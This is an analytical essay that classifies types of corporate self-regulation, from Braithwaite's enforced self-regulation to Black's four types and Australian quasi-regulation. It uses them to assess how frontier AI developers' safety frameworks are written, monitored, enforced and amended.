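# Types of self-regulation and the place of frontier AI safety frameworks among them

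## What frontier AI safety frameworks are

In self-regulation, a firm or an industry writes, and usually also applies, the rules for its own conduct. Scholars distinguish several types, ranging from rules a firm adopts voluntarily to rules the state compels it to write and punishes it for breaking. Frontier AI safety frameworks are a recent case that is hard to classify. A safety framework is a company's written policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its AI models. The first came out in September 2023, before any law required one, and California and the European Union have since attached legal duties to them.

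*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) defines a framework as a corporate policy that outlines a company's risk management practices and justifies how those practices keep risk at an acceptable level. Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. There is no single threshold for the frontier, and each law sets its own. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The frameworks have different titles (responsible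 scaling policy, preparedness framework, frontier safety framework) but much the same purpose.

The examples below come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026; version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April 2026; and version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was replacing its framework.

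All three companies limit these documents to the most severe harms. Anthropic gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples of catastrophic risk, and covers other misuse in a separate usage policy. By contrast, METR notes that Cohere's framework also covers insecure code and discriminatory outputs.

### What a framework contains

A framework usually starts with a capability threshold, which describes something a model might be able to do that would make severe harm more likely unless the developer added protection. A model reaches Google DeepMind's "Cyber uplift level 1" threshold if it helps with high-impact cyber attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Anthropic has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate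 science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them. OpenAI has two tiers. In the passages METR quotes, a High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and a Critical capability opens a new route with no ready precedent.

These are written descriptions, so somebody has to judge whether a given model fits them. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks often use terms such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Such conditions are hard to define, partly for technical reasons. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends, among other things, on whether AI has doubled the rate of AI progress. The company reworded that definition in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

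Developers use evaluations to test whether a model has reached a threshold. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and reassesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities that could change the earlier judgement about risk. It also sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to be triggered before a model could reach the critical level between two assessments. When a model triggers one, the company analyses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. Low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, are exempt if the company's own governance body accepts the remaining risk.

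A model may fail a test only because the testers did not try hard enough. Developers use the term elicitation for the effort to draw out everything a model can do, for instance by giving it tools or more computing time. Anthropic (2026) records on its page of policy updates that some evaluations in the policy's first year lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk of seriously underestimating a model's abilities to be low, but an outsider could hardly have checked that judgement, since Anthropic ran the tests, chose the methods and interpreted the results.

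A framework links thresholds to safeguards, which makes it more than a research plan. Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who stole them could remove the developer's built-in protections. Others limit what users can do with a released model, through filters on requests and answers, identity checks and account monitoring. For its cyber threshold, Google DeepMind recommends protecting the weights at "Security level 2+", which is the second level of a scale from the research institute RAND plus measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It argues against a higher level because defenders can automate too, so the harm to innovation would probably outweigh the added security.

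According to the text that METR reproduces, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a High model, and must have them even during development for a Critical model, whatever its plans for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find new security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing each step. Crossing a threshold triggers the developer's commitment, which the developer breaks only if it then goes ahead without the safeguards.

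Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison contained conditions for halting deployment if safeguards are not ready, and eight contained conditions for halting development. It is less clear how firm those conditions are. Stelling and colleagues pointed to phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" around significant steps such as a pause, and found it unclear who holds the final decision or a veto.

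Each company's internal governance is supposed to determine whether a model's risks are acceptable. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, decide together whether a risk assessment is adequate and what follows for development or release. They need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway. Google DeepMind's framework is less specific, requiring only that "the appropriate governance function" find the remaining risk acceptable before a model at a critical level is released externally. In 2025, most companies had put little about internal governance in writing. When Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from established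 risk management, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The scores measure what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do, and predate the current Anthropic and Google DeepMind texts.

The last component is the set of rules for changing the document, which developers do often. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. *The Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind's web page on its policy, lists four versions since May 2024, and the current text provides for a review at least once a year. Developers defend these changes by saying, correctly, that the science is young. But an amendment can also relax a rule that has become inconvenient, and outsiders may find it hard to tell this from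 a change prompted by new science. In its 2024 review, Anthropic found that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. It explained that the delay had allowed better tests, and the new version lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That may well have been the right decision, but the company that missed the deadline had also set it, judged the lapse harmless and extended it.

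### Six jobs in a system of rules

That episode is easier to describe if one separates the jobs that somebody has to do in any system of rules. Somebody must start it, write the rules, approve them, monitor whether people keep them, punish breaches and amend the text. Stelling and colleagues come near to this when they ask of each framework "who does what, and who verifies how it is done", though they ask it mainly about roles inside the company. The same questions apply to governments, auditors and industry bodies. Anthropic's policy gives these answers:

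| Job | What it involves | Who does it under Anthropic's version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Deciding that there will be rules at all | Anthropic, which calls the policy "voluntary" |
| Writing | Choosing thresholds, safeguards and exceptions | Anthropic; the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes |
| Approving | Bringing the text into force | The board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
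| Monitoring | Finding out whether the company keeps the rules | The Responsible Scaling Officer, staff who report suspected breaches, and a third party that Anthropic commissions about once a year |
| Punishing | Imposing a cost for a breach | Anthropic, through "corrective action"; the policy contains no outside penalty |
| Amending | Changing or withdrawing a rule | The board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust |

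No government official appears in the right-hand column. The nearest thing to an outsider is the annual reviewer, whom Anthropic hires to check whether it took the steps it had promised, not whether the resulting decisions were safe. Anthropic must get a fuller outside review, with published comments, only when a risk report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and the public version omits so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. The trust can also request one. The wording of that threshold, which Anthropic has revised twice, therefore helps determine when outside review is required.

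OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, describes a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, evaluate the company's models for alignment, along with its safeguards and monitoring systems, from a secure environment on its premises. This gives outsiders a closer view than a published report could. However, OpenAI set up the scheme, and an assessor who finds a breach can report it and, within the agreed rules, publish it, but has no power to fine the company or stop a release.

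Types of self-regulation differ in who does each of the six jobs. A government may do none of them. It may only threaten legislation, which leads the industry to start a scheme to avoid it. It may order firms to write rules but set few requirements for their content, insist on approving the rules before they take effect, or leave the writing entirely to firms and punish violations itself. Each of these arrangements has one or more names in the literature, and authors do not always use the names in the same way. Classifying schemes by who does each job is more reliable than going by their names, because two schemes called "self-regulation" can have almost nothing in common except that a company drafted the rules.

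### The sample commitment

A hypothetical case shows the differences. A developer promises in its safety framework not to release any model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended computer systems by itself until it has a working monitoring system to detect and block customers who use the model for attacks. The developer's evaluations then show that a new model has this ability, and the monitoring system fails its tests. The developer releases the model without the monitoring system while the promise is still on its website.

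The case is hypothetical and simpler than most real ones. OpenAI's rule for High models comes closest to it, though "sufficiently minimize" is more open to argument than a named safeguard with a test. Google DeepMind allows itself to consider what other companies' models can already do, so it could argue that a release adds little risk even when its own protections are imperfect. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework has no cyber threshold, although METR listed cyber operations among the threats that version 2.2 covered. An outsider might spend months establishing whether a company had broken commitments like these. Stelling and colleagues say a main weakness of current frameworks is that their commitments are often too vague for anyone to determine whether a company has kept them. The sample commitment avoids that problem, which leaves only the question of what happens after a clear breach.

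Who can act when a developer breaches its framework depends on the type of self-regulation. If the developer does all six jobs itself, anyone may criticise the release, and an employee may file an internal report, but nobody outside the company can use the framework to demand that it withdraw the model. Any penalty under the framework comes from the developer's own management or board. If a regulator had approved the framework, the regulator could object that the company had departed from the agreed text. If a statute required compliance with the framework, a public authority could take the developer to court for a breach.

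A promise that appears only in a company's own policy may also have a different legal standing from one that the company has repeated in a compliance document. Some developers now keep separate documents for their own policy and for the law. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, while calling the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. Anthropic likewise uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond its policy.

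The developer in the example broke a promise that was still in force, but it might have withdrawn the promise first. Anthropic's amendment rule requires board approval, consultation with the trust and publication of the new text on or before the day it takes effect. There is no notice period, so a company with the same rule could publish the deletion and release the model later the same day without breaching its framework. If changes needed a regulator's consent, the old promise would bind the company until the regulator agreed. Where the law punishes breaches but lets the company decide what its framework contains, a developer could be fined for breaking a promise but not for removing it beforehand.

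## First definitions of enforced self-regulation and co-regulation, 1982 to 1992

The idea that a company could write its own rules and still face prosecution for breaking them comes from criminology. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed it as a way to control corporate crime. He argued that governments could never afford enough inspectors to check every workplace, set of accounts and product design, and that detailed government rules caused delay and discouraged innovation. He also thought it naive to trust companies to regulate themselves. Under his proposal, companies would write and police the rules, and the state could reject the rules and punish breaches.

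Scott, in *The regulatory state and beyond*, considers the article significant because it recognised what businesses could contribute while keeping the state central to setting norms, monitoring and enforcement. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) revised the proposal and distinguished it from co-regulation, in which an industry association regulates its members with some government oversight.

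### How the 1982 model works

The government first compels each company to write a set of rules for its own circumstances. The company submits them to a regulatory agency, which approves ("ratifies") them or sends them back if they are too lax. Before the agency decides, citizens' groups and other interested parties can comment. Braithwaite wanted them involved even though this could slow the decision. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission took six months on average to approve a permit to build a nuclear plant when only the applicant took part, and 29 months when an outside party had full standing.

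The company must also set up and pay for an internal compliance group, which looks for violations and recommends discipline for the people responsible. Government inspectors spend most of their time checking that this group is independent of management and auditing how tough it is, partly by counting the violators the company has disciplined. They also make occasional spot checks of their own. Firms too small to afford a compliance group would still have ordinary government inspections.

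Management can overrule the compliance group, but the group's director must then report this to the agency, and failing to do so is a crime. The group's routine reports stay private as long as management follows its advice. Braithwaite arrived at this compromise after looking at US drug-testing laboratories, where companies had argued that internal inspectors would write less frankly if officials and consumer groups could read their findings. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had planned to have full access to the reports, but accepted the argument and decided that its inspectors would not ask for them. Under Braithwaite's version, the agency would hear about any warning that management ignored and could still prosecute a hidden violation that its own inspectors discovered.

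Finally, breaking a ratified rule is an offence. Braithwaite argued that this could make prosecution easier, using company accounts as an example. Most countries required accounts to be "true and fair" or to follow accepted standards, and a company could usually find an eminent accountant to defend in court whatever it had done. If the company had written specific accounting rules for itself and an agency had ratified them, the prosecutor would only have to show that the company had broken them. An agency could also send back vague rules at the approval stage, like the wording Stelling and colleagues found in AI safety frameworks.

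### Setting a minimum for approval

A company that writes its own rules may well write rules that are easy to meet, so the legislature has to tell the agency which rules to refuse. Braithwaite's example was a coal mining law under which companies would write the safety rules and the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration would approve them.

The law might declare that the minimum level of safety under the 1977 mine safety act was too low, and forbid the agency to approve any rules that did not guarantee better results. It might also bar the agency from accepting the industry's "state of the art", since American underground mines had 0.75 deaths per thousand workers in 1974, compared with 0.19 in British mines. Or it might require the agency to use the approval process to halve deaths and injuries by a certain year.

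He also suggested using the safer companies as a benchmark. A presidential commission had found 21 lost-workday injuries per 200,000 working hours (roughly a year's work for a hundred people) in Westmoreland Coal's underground mines, compared with 3 in United States Steel's. Five of the twenty largest producers had rates below 6. The law could therefore let the agency approve a company's rules only if it expected them, and the company's enforcement of them, to bring the average injury rate below 6. If Westmoreland submitted rules that described its existing practice, the agency would return them. Westmoreland could then choose its own ways to improve, if it convinced the agency they would work.

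The minimum standard need not be the same for every company. Braithwaite borrowed an argument from the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser, who showed that tightening a uniform standard can eventually make overall performance worse. Compliance becomes more expensive as the standard rises, while the expected penalty stays about the same, so more firms choose not to comply. Firms with old plants reach that point at a lower standard than firms about to build new ones. An agency that approves rules company by company can demand more from the firms that can comply cheaply.

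The coal example is unusually simple because injury rates provide a basis for setting a target. For other fields, Braithwaite suggested a list of criteria that every set of rules must meet, an acceptable range of costs and benefits, or, for the environment, a level of threat that is intolerable under all circumstances. Frontier AI is closer to the environmental case because nobody has a yearly rate of catastrophes from which to set a target.

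### Evidence for inspecting from inside

Braithwaite argued for moving inspection into companies partly because it would widen coverage. In the United States, the National Association of Securities Dealers inspected 45% of its members in 1968 for violations of the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator. In 1969, the SEC's own inspectors reached 5.5% of the dealers who did not belong to the association.

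The gap is large, but the figures come from different years and different groups of dealers. They count inspections but don't show how many violations inspectors found or what happened next. They also concern an industry association, whereas Braithwaite's model depends on compliance groups within single firms. Ayres and Braithwaite repeated the figures in 1992 as evidence for "industry association self-regulation", which is a more accurate label.

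His evidence on the depth of inspections came from individual companies. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, a team from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year, usually three people who stayed for more than a week. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. Internal inspectors in the industry tended to have better training and knew the company's products. They could also use methods that officials could not. One quality manager suspected that his laboratory staff would treat a weak test result as a mistake and record the product as full strength, so he occasionally gave them understrength samples without telling them, to see whether they would report the weakness.

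This evidence comes from interviews, mostly with the more reputable firms in one industry. Braithwaite and a colleague spoke to over 200 senior executives in fifty transnational companies, often promising confidentiality, so readers cannot check the executives' stories. He did not claim that these stories proved much about motives. He wrote that companies may be better able than government to find violations, but not necessarily more willing to act on them. He expected companies with voluntary programmes to stop violations that cost them money, and some that cost them nothing, but usually to ignore recommendations that went much further. His remedy was the duty to report when a recommendation was overruled, backed by prosecution.

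### Partial versions and the California programme

In 1982 no scheme combined the model's two main elements: public enforcement of privately written rules, and private enforcement that the state requires and monitors. Braithwaite found examples of each separately.

American coal mines provided the clearest example of privately written and publicly ratified rules. Companies wrote plans for supporting mine roofs, and a federal agency approved them. After a roof fall killed one miner and injured another, a court sentenced an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company to sixty days in prison for failing to follow the approved plan. Braithwaite knew of no other executive who had gone to prison for breaking such rules.

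Chrysler departed from specifications in an approved application under the Clean Air Act, but argued that its vehicles still met the federal emission limits. A court upheld the penalties anyway, which established that a company could be liable for breaking its own approved terms even if it had met the general standard behind them.

The rules on oil spills went further than Braithwaite's model because companies could be penalized for departing from plans that no agency had approved. Companies that handled oil had to write a spill prevention plan and have a professional engineer certify it, and could face civil penalties of $5,000 a day for departing from it. The Environmental Protection Agency reviewed the plan only after a spill.

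The closest example of the second element, monitored private enforcement, was the quality assurance unit that the FDA required in drug-testing laboratories, but the FDA wrote the rules that the unit applied. The government also wrote the rules in a California workplace safety programme that Joseph Rees studied for his doctorate and then in a 1988 book. Braithwaite had mentioned the programme's first site in a footnote.

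The Los Angeles Times, in *Relief From OSHA* (1986), described how the programme worked. Midway through construction of the San Onofre nuclear power plant, the state safety agency, Cal/OSHA, stopped its routine inspections. A committee of two employees and two representatives of the contractor, Bechtel, took over checking that the site met the state's requirements. Injuries fell by 40% over the next two years. The programme later expanded to seven construction sites and five companies, and Rees told the newspaper that each contractor had improved on its own record for comparable projects. The publisher's description of Rees's *Reforming the Workplace* (1988) also presents the programme as a success and a model for other agencies.

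The results are encouraging, but only contractors with exemplary safety records could join. The reported comparisons are between the contractors' results and their own past records, so they do not show how similar sites fared under government inspection. At San Onofre, the work presumably changed as the plant neared completion, which could also have affected injuries. Rees found that contractors cared little about escaping inspections and much more about the cost of compensating injured workers, so a company with less to lose from accidents might not have behaved as well.

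Rees's interviews, which Ayres and Braithwaite quote, suggest one reason the committees may have helped. A construction worker said that a correction from the safety engineer would aggravate him because the engineer was "just not one of us". Labour representatives found they could be much blunter without causing lasting resentment. These accounts support giving workers a place in a compliance group, but they offer little evidence about whether such a group could stand up to senior management.

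### One firm or a whole industry

In 1992 Ayres and Braithwaite distinguished enforced self-regulation from co-regulation, which they took to mean self-regulation by an industry association with some government oversight, ratification, or both. Under enforced self-regulation, a single firm negotiates its own rules with the state. Government can approve the rules in both cases, but they differ in who writes the rules and how many companies the rules cover.

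Their example of co-regulation was an Australian code of conduct for computerised supermarket checkouts. The retailers' association negotiated it with the Trade Practices Commission, a government body, and with consumer groups. A customer who noticed a wrong price at the checkout got the product free, so shoppers enforced the code themselves. The retailers preferred the code to a bill in one Australian parliament that would have required a price on every item. The legal scholar Julia Black later classed self-regulation adopted under that kind of pressure as a separate type, coerced self-regulation.

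The scheme would have been enforced self-regulation if each supermarket chain had written its own pricing rules, submitted them to the commission and faced prosecution for breaking them. Ayres and Braithwaite thought enforced self-regulation was more radical than co-regulation, but in their wider theory they treated both as intermediate steps between leaving an industry alone and imposing government rules on it.

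They also explained that "enforced" has two senses: the state requires the firm to regulate itself, and the state can enforce the rules that the firm has written. A voluntary framework on a company's website meets neither condition. The oil-spill plans met both but still fell short of the full model, because nobody in government had ratified them. This distinction is relevant to later laws such as California's SB 53.

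The book changed the model in two ways. It gave public interest groups a larger role, with seats on the internal inspection group where feasible, such as a union's seat on a workplace safety team. Ayres and Braithwaite also suggested that an agency could publish default rules and let firms replace them with their own. Small firms could accept the defaults instead of drafting their own rules. Strict defaults would give larger firms a reason to propose rules that suited them better, which they would have to justify.

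### Objections to the model and Braithwaite's replies

Braithwaite listed nine weaknesses in 1982 and answered each of them, some more convincingly than others. He began with the cost to the agency of approving separate rules for every company. He replied that rules for one company are simpler to check, because officials need not consider how a different firm might exploit the wording. Mine officials had told him that most plans took only a couple of person-days to approve once the process was familiar, although an innovative plan could take thirty. He admitted that approval might still cost more than simpler rules saved, but guessed that it would not, and expected cheaper enforcement to make up any difference.

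Companies would also face paperwork and delay. Braithwaite answered that any reputable company already writes such rules, and would gain from following one rulebook instead of two. The California programme gives some reason to doubt this. Bechtel's 1979 agreement was five pages long, but by 1986 Cal/OSHA needed 33 pages to explain the scheme. Safety managers told the Los Angeles Times that long application forms and reviews had made them less enthusiastic.

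Ayres and Braithwaite added an objection missing from the original article, that moving inspection into companies saves the government money but may cost society more overall. They conceded the point for industries of small firms, and for fields such as nursing homes, where a government inspector can carry good ideas from one place to the next.

Another worry was that business would find it easier to win over the regulator. A national campaign group might fight a weak national pollution standard but overlook a weak permit for one factory. Braithwaite replied that local people sometimes care more, and cited miners whose protests had made the federal agency withdraw its approval of roof plans. He thought local bargaining was too dangerous to allow for some hazards. He wanted the limit on coal dust, for instance, to be national, and thought a mine that could not meet it should close.

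Braithwaite dealt quickly with the fear of "industrial absolutism", Justice Louis Brandeis's phrase for the unchecked power of large corporations. He said that companies already write rules and punish employees under them, and that his model would at least give an elected government a veto. This is a fair answer about the rules, but government auditors would also judge a compliance group partly by how many people the company had disciplined, which could encourage it to punish staff too readily. He could only hope that better protections for accused employees would accompany the scheme.

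Two of the objections were legal. The first was that Western legal systems might refuse to treat a private rule as enforceable law. In 1936 the US Supreme Court had struck down a law that let coal producers set prices and working conditions. Braithwaite replied that courts had since accepted schemes in which government kept the final authority, and that they already used private norms such as medical codes of ethics. The second objection was that different rules for different companies might weaken the moral force of the law. He answered that agencies must insist on the important absolute standards in every set of rules, and that more convictions would attach more stigma to corporate crime. The claim about stigma depends on prosecutors winning more cases, which he had argued would happen but could not yet show.

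The economist Thomas Schelling had observed that managers often struggle to get their own staff to obey, for instance over safety helmets, and do better when they can say that the government insists. Braithwaite argued that this counts against voluntary self-regulation but supports enforced self-regulation, because a ratified rule has the government's backing.

Braithwaite had much less to say against the charge that companies would write their rules to evade the spirit of the law. Their lawyers would spend longer on the text than any official could, and would surely slip in provisions whose effect the agency did not understand. He wrote that there was "no satisfactory answer" except that companies find ways around every system of control. He suspected that simple rules for one company would be no easier to evade than complicated rules for everyone, but left the question to future research.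 He suggested penalizing companies more heavily for avoiding writing rules at all than for breaking them.

Readers of Braithwaite's drafts worried most about the independence of the compliance group. Its staff might put loyalty to the company first, or management might pressure them through budgets, promotions and office space. Braithwaite proposed that the group's director report to the chief executive or to a committee of the board, and that other compliance staff control promotions within the group. He had seen this work in some American drug companies, where only the president could overrule the quality director's decision on a batch of drugs, and had to do so in writing. A president had little reason to take personal responsibility for one doubtful batch. But a new AI model may be worth far more to a developer than one batch of pills is to a drug company, so the chief executive would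 have a stronger motive to overrule the compliance group.

Braithwaite admitted that no arrangement could guarantee independence. He thought the best protection was the criminal penalty for failing to report, which works only if the agency audits often enough for a silent director to fear discovery. In *Self-Regulation and Self-Governance*, Estlund later raised the same problem with applying *Responsive Regulation* to American workplaces. One study had calculated that federal safety officers inspected any given workplace once every 107 years on average, and fines were usually modest. Estlund warned that without much stronger enforcement, such a system might be deregulation in disguise. Estlund also doubted that employees whom a company can dismiss at will make reliable watchdogs, unless a union or another outside organisation supports them.

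### The sample commitment under the full model

In the sample case, the developer releases a model capable of cyber attacks even though the monitoring system it promised has failed its tests. Under Braithwaite's full model, a statute would have required the developer to write rules for this danger, and an agency would have approved the promise after hearing from outside groups. The agency could have rejected a vaguer promise, or one that set the capability threshold too high.

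Once the tests failed, the compliance group would tell management to hold the release. If management refused, the group's director would have to inform the agency or risk prosecution. The report might reach the agency before the release, but Braithwaite set no deadline for it and gave the agency no power to stop a product while a case was pending. He expected the threat of investigation and bad publicity to persuade most managers to give way. Anthropic's policy, by comparison, does not require its Responsible Scaling Officer to tell a regulator about a disagreement with the chief executive.

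If the developer went ahead, the release itself would be an offence. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone had used the model in an attack, and they could use the compliance group's warning as evidence. On the reasoning in the Chrysler case, the developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model was safe enough under the general statutory standard. Braithwaite expected a successful case to end with a court order to follow the compliance group's advice, which here would presumably mean withdrawing the model until the monitoring worked. If the developer had already published the model's weights, the order would come too late to recover the copies. Braithwaite left the size of penalties and the treatment of intent for later work, so his proposal does not settle whether a fine would outweigh the profits from an early release.

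Deleting the promise on the morning of the release would not help the developer either, because the agency could refuse to ratify the change if the remaining rules fell below the legislature's minimum.

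## Voluntary, coerced, sanctioned and mandated self-regulation, 1995 to 2010

Braithwaite's model is only one way to divide the work of regulation between companies and the state. In the 1990s many governments were looking for alternatives to detailed legislation, and the Australian government required its officials to consider self-regulation among their first options. Scholars and officials produced several sets of names for the different arrangements, and these sets overlap and sometimes contradict one another.

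### Autonomy and legal force

Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, an entry in an encyclopedia of law and economics, noted that the term, taken literally, would cover any standard that a firm's management sets for itself. Lawyers usually reserve it for arrangements involving a collective constraint that does not come directly from government and that changes what individuals would otherwise do in the market. Many arrangements fit that description, so Ogus placed them on two scales, which he credited to earlier work by Alan Page and Rob Baggott.

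One scale ranks self-regulation by its autonomy from government. Rules private to a firm or group are at one end, and rules that a minister or an independent public authority approves are at the other. In between, representatives of the public interest take part in decisions but cannot determine the outcome.

The other scale measures legal force, and Ogus described four levels. Rules at the highest level are formally binding, and breaching them leads to sanctions under public or private law. Codes of practice at the second level apply by presumption, so an alleged offender can avoid sanctions by showing that some other conduct met the regulatory goals well enough. Norms at the third level are backed only by non-legal sanctions, such as ostracism. Standards at the lowest level are purely voluntary.

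A scheme's autonomy and its legal force can vary independently. The American oil-spill plans that Braithwaite described had a good deal of autonomy, since no agency approved them, but a company could face penalties for departing from its plan. A minister could also approve a code that nobody can enforce in court. Anthropic's policy, taken by itself, has a lot of autonomy and very little legal force.

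Ogus also explained why a legislature might hand rule-making to an industry body. The body knows more about the trade than a public agency does, so it can write and interpret standards more cheaply, and firms may cooperate with it more readily. Its procedures are also less formal, so it can amend standards faster and at lower cost. The industry usually pays the body's running costs.

The main objection is that such bodies can use their powers to help their members. A body that issues licences can keep competitors out and so raise prices. Ogus cited strong evidence of excess earnings under licensing schemes for eyeglass suppliers, dry cleaners, lawyers and dentists, though studies of architects and some medical professions were less conclusive. Research on advertising suggested that industry bodies began to enforce their rules aggressively only when they saw a threat of government intervention.

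In 1995 Ogus argued that self-regulatory bodies should compete, so that customers could choose between different combinations of price and standards. His 1997 entry added two conditions, that customers can tell what each set of standards means and that their purchases do not significantly harm third parties. Frontier developers already have rival frameworks, but these meet neither condition. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept its commitments, and the victims of a cyber attack or an engineered disease would mostly be people who had never chosen that company's product. Competition therefore gives little reason to expect strict frameworks.

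### Black's four types

The legal scholar Julia Black divided self-regulation into four types in 1996 and restated them in 2001. Each type describes a relationship between government and a collective, such as a trade association or a profession.

In voluntary self-regulation, the government is not involved, directly or indirectly, in promoting or requiring the scheme. If a minister had encouraged an industry to write a code, the code would arguably not count as voluntary, even if every company remained free to ignore the minister.

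In coerced self-regulation, the industry writes and imposes the rules itself, but only in response to a threat of statutory regulation. The government may already have taken reserve powers to impose rules if the industry does not. Because coercion is a claim about causes, showing that a bill was pending at the time is not enough to establish it. There must also be some reason to think that the industry would not have acted without the threat, and companies have little incentive to provide one.

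In sanctioned self-regulation, the collective writes the rules and government then approves them. "Sanctioned" here means approved, not penalized. In mandated self-regulation, government requires or designates a collective to write and enforce rules within a broad framework that government has set.

These types can overlap. If an industry wrote a code because ministers threatened a law, then submitted the code to them for approval, the scheme would be both coerced and sanctioned. Only voluntary self-regulation excludes the other three by definition.

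Black added variants that depend on the role of people outside both government and the industry. In verified self-regulation, third parties such as auditors or campaign groups monitor compliance. Black's example was the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. In accredited self-regulation, another non-governmental body, such as a standards council, accredits the rules and the industry's compliance with them. Consumers or local residents may also sit on the panels that write rules or hear disciplinary cases. Any of these variants can be combined with one of the four main types.

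Verification in Black's sense gives outsiders the main responsibility for monitoring, so the annual review that Anthropic commissions is only an element of it.

Black also distrusted the word "self-regulation". "Self" suggests that the controller and the controlled are the same person, so the central difficulty of regulation, how to influence other people, seems to disappear. But a dealer at an investment bank does not experience the bank's voluntary rules as self-control, because compliance officers and internal auditors impose them on him. The bank's departments may also want different things, and the compliance staff may lack the knowledge or standing to get their way.

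The term can therefore make a scheme sound better than it is before anyone has looked at how it works. Black warned that self-regulation could move commands and penalties from the state to an association or a firm, along with all their usual weaknesses. When a product team at an AI developer wants to release a model, the safety staff face much the same problem as a government inspector would, except that they also work for the company.

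### The Australian division

In Australia, small firms complained that unofficial codes and guidelines could burden them as much as legislation, without the cost-benefit analysis that new legislation required, and the government set up a committee to investigate. A consultant to the industry department identified more than 30,000 codes, standards and specifications, some of them mandatory. The consultant found the semi-official ones especially hard to track because governments had no formal way of announcing that they had adopted one.

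*Grey-Letter Law* (Commonwealth Interdepartmental Committee on Quasi-regulation, 1997) arranged regulation on a spectrum from self-regulation, with no government involvement, to explicit government regulation, or "black-letter law". Between them it placed quasi-regulation, in which government influences businesses to comply with rules that are not part of explicit government regulation. The Productivity Commission's later *A Guide to Regulation* added co-regulation between quasi-regulation and explicit regulation, making four forms.

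Under its definition of self-regulation, industry writes the rules and is solely responsible for enforcing them, although government may give some advice. This is slightly looser than Black's voluntary type. Quasi-regulation covers rules that have some government endorsement or support but no direct legal force. For example, the Commonwealth, state and territory governments endorsed a 1986 code for payments with a card and a personal identification number, which industry, consumer and government representatives had helped to develop. Penalties under quasi-regulation can be serious, and a company that broke the national code for the construction industry could lose some or all of its government work.

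In co-regulation, industry develops and administers its own arrangements and government passes legislation to make them enforceable. The Productivity Commission listed six ways to do this. Parliament can delegate power to an industry to regulate and enforce codes, or make companies' undertakings to comply with codes enforceable. It can set standards that an industry code may override. It can keep a reserve power to introduce a code, or require the industry to have one and let government impose one if it does not. Finally, it can prescribe an existing code as mandatory or voluntary.

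"Voluntary" has an unusual meaning in the last option. Under Australia's Trade Practices Act, the authorities could enforce a mandatory code against every business in the industry and a voluntary code only against businesses that had signed it. A business could choose whether to sign a voluntary code, but once it signed, it faced legal remedies for a breach. People who describe AI safety commitments as voluntary may mean that a company was free to make them, that it is free to break them, or both.

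The committee also counted some cases where courts had given weight to voluntary standards. In 1995 a South Australian judge treated a failure to meet a voluntary standard for kerb height as one factor in deciding whether a property owner had been negligent. Neither the legislature nor the standard's writers had made it binding. Someone harmed by an AI model might similarly cite the developer's broken promise as evidence of carelessness, but a case about kerbs is weak evidence of how a court elsewhere would treat that argument.

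Australian government guidance still reflected the idea of quasi-regulation long afterwards. The Department of Industry's *Industry Officer's Guide to Regulation Reform* (2019) defines regulation as any rule that government endorses and expects people to follow. Under that definition, a government could turn a company's safety framework into regulation without passing a law, by endorsing it and making clear that it expected compliance.

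### Regulating how firms plan

Black and the Australian officials focused mainly on industries that write rules together, while other scholars looked at laws that require each firm to plan for a risk. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) distinguished three types of regulation by the point at which government intervenes in a firm's activities. Technology-based regulation specifies the equipment a firm must use or the steps it must follow. Performance-based regulation sets the results it must achieve or avoid. Management-based regulation requires the firm to plan and make internal rules for a public goal, but lets it work out the details.

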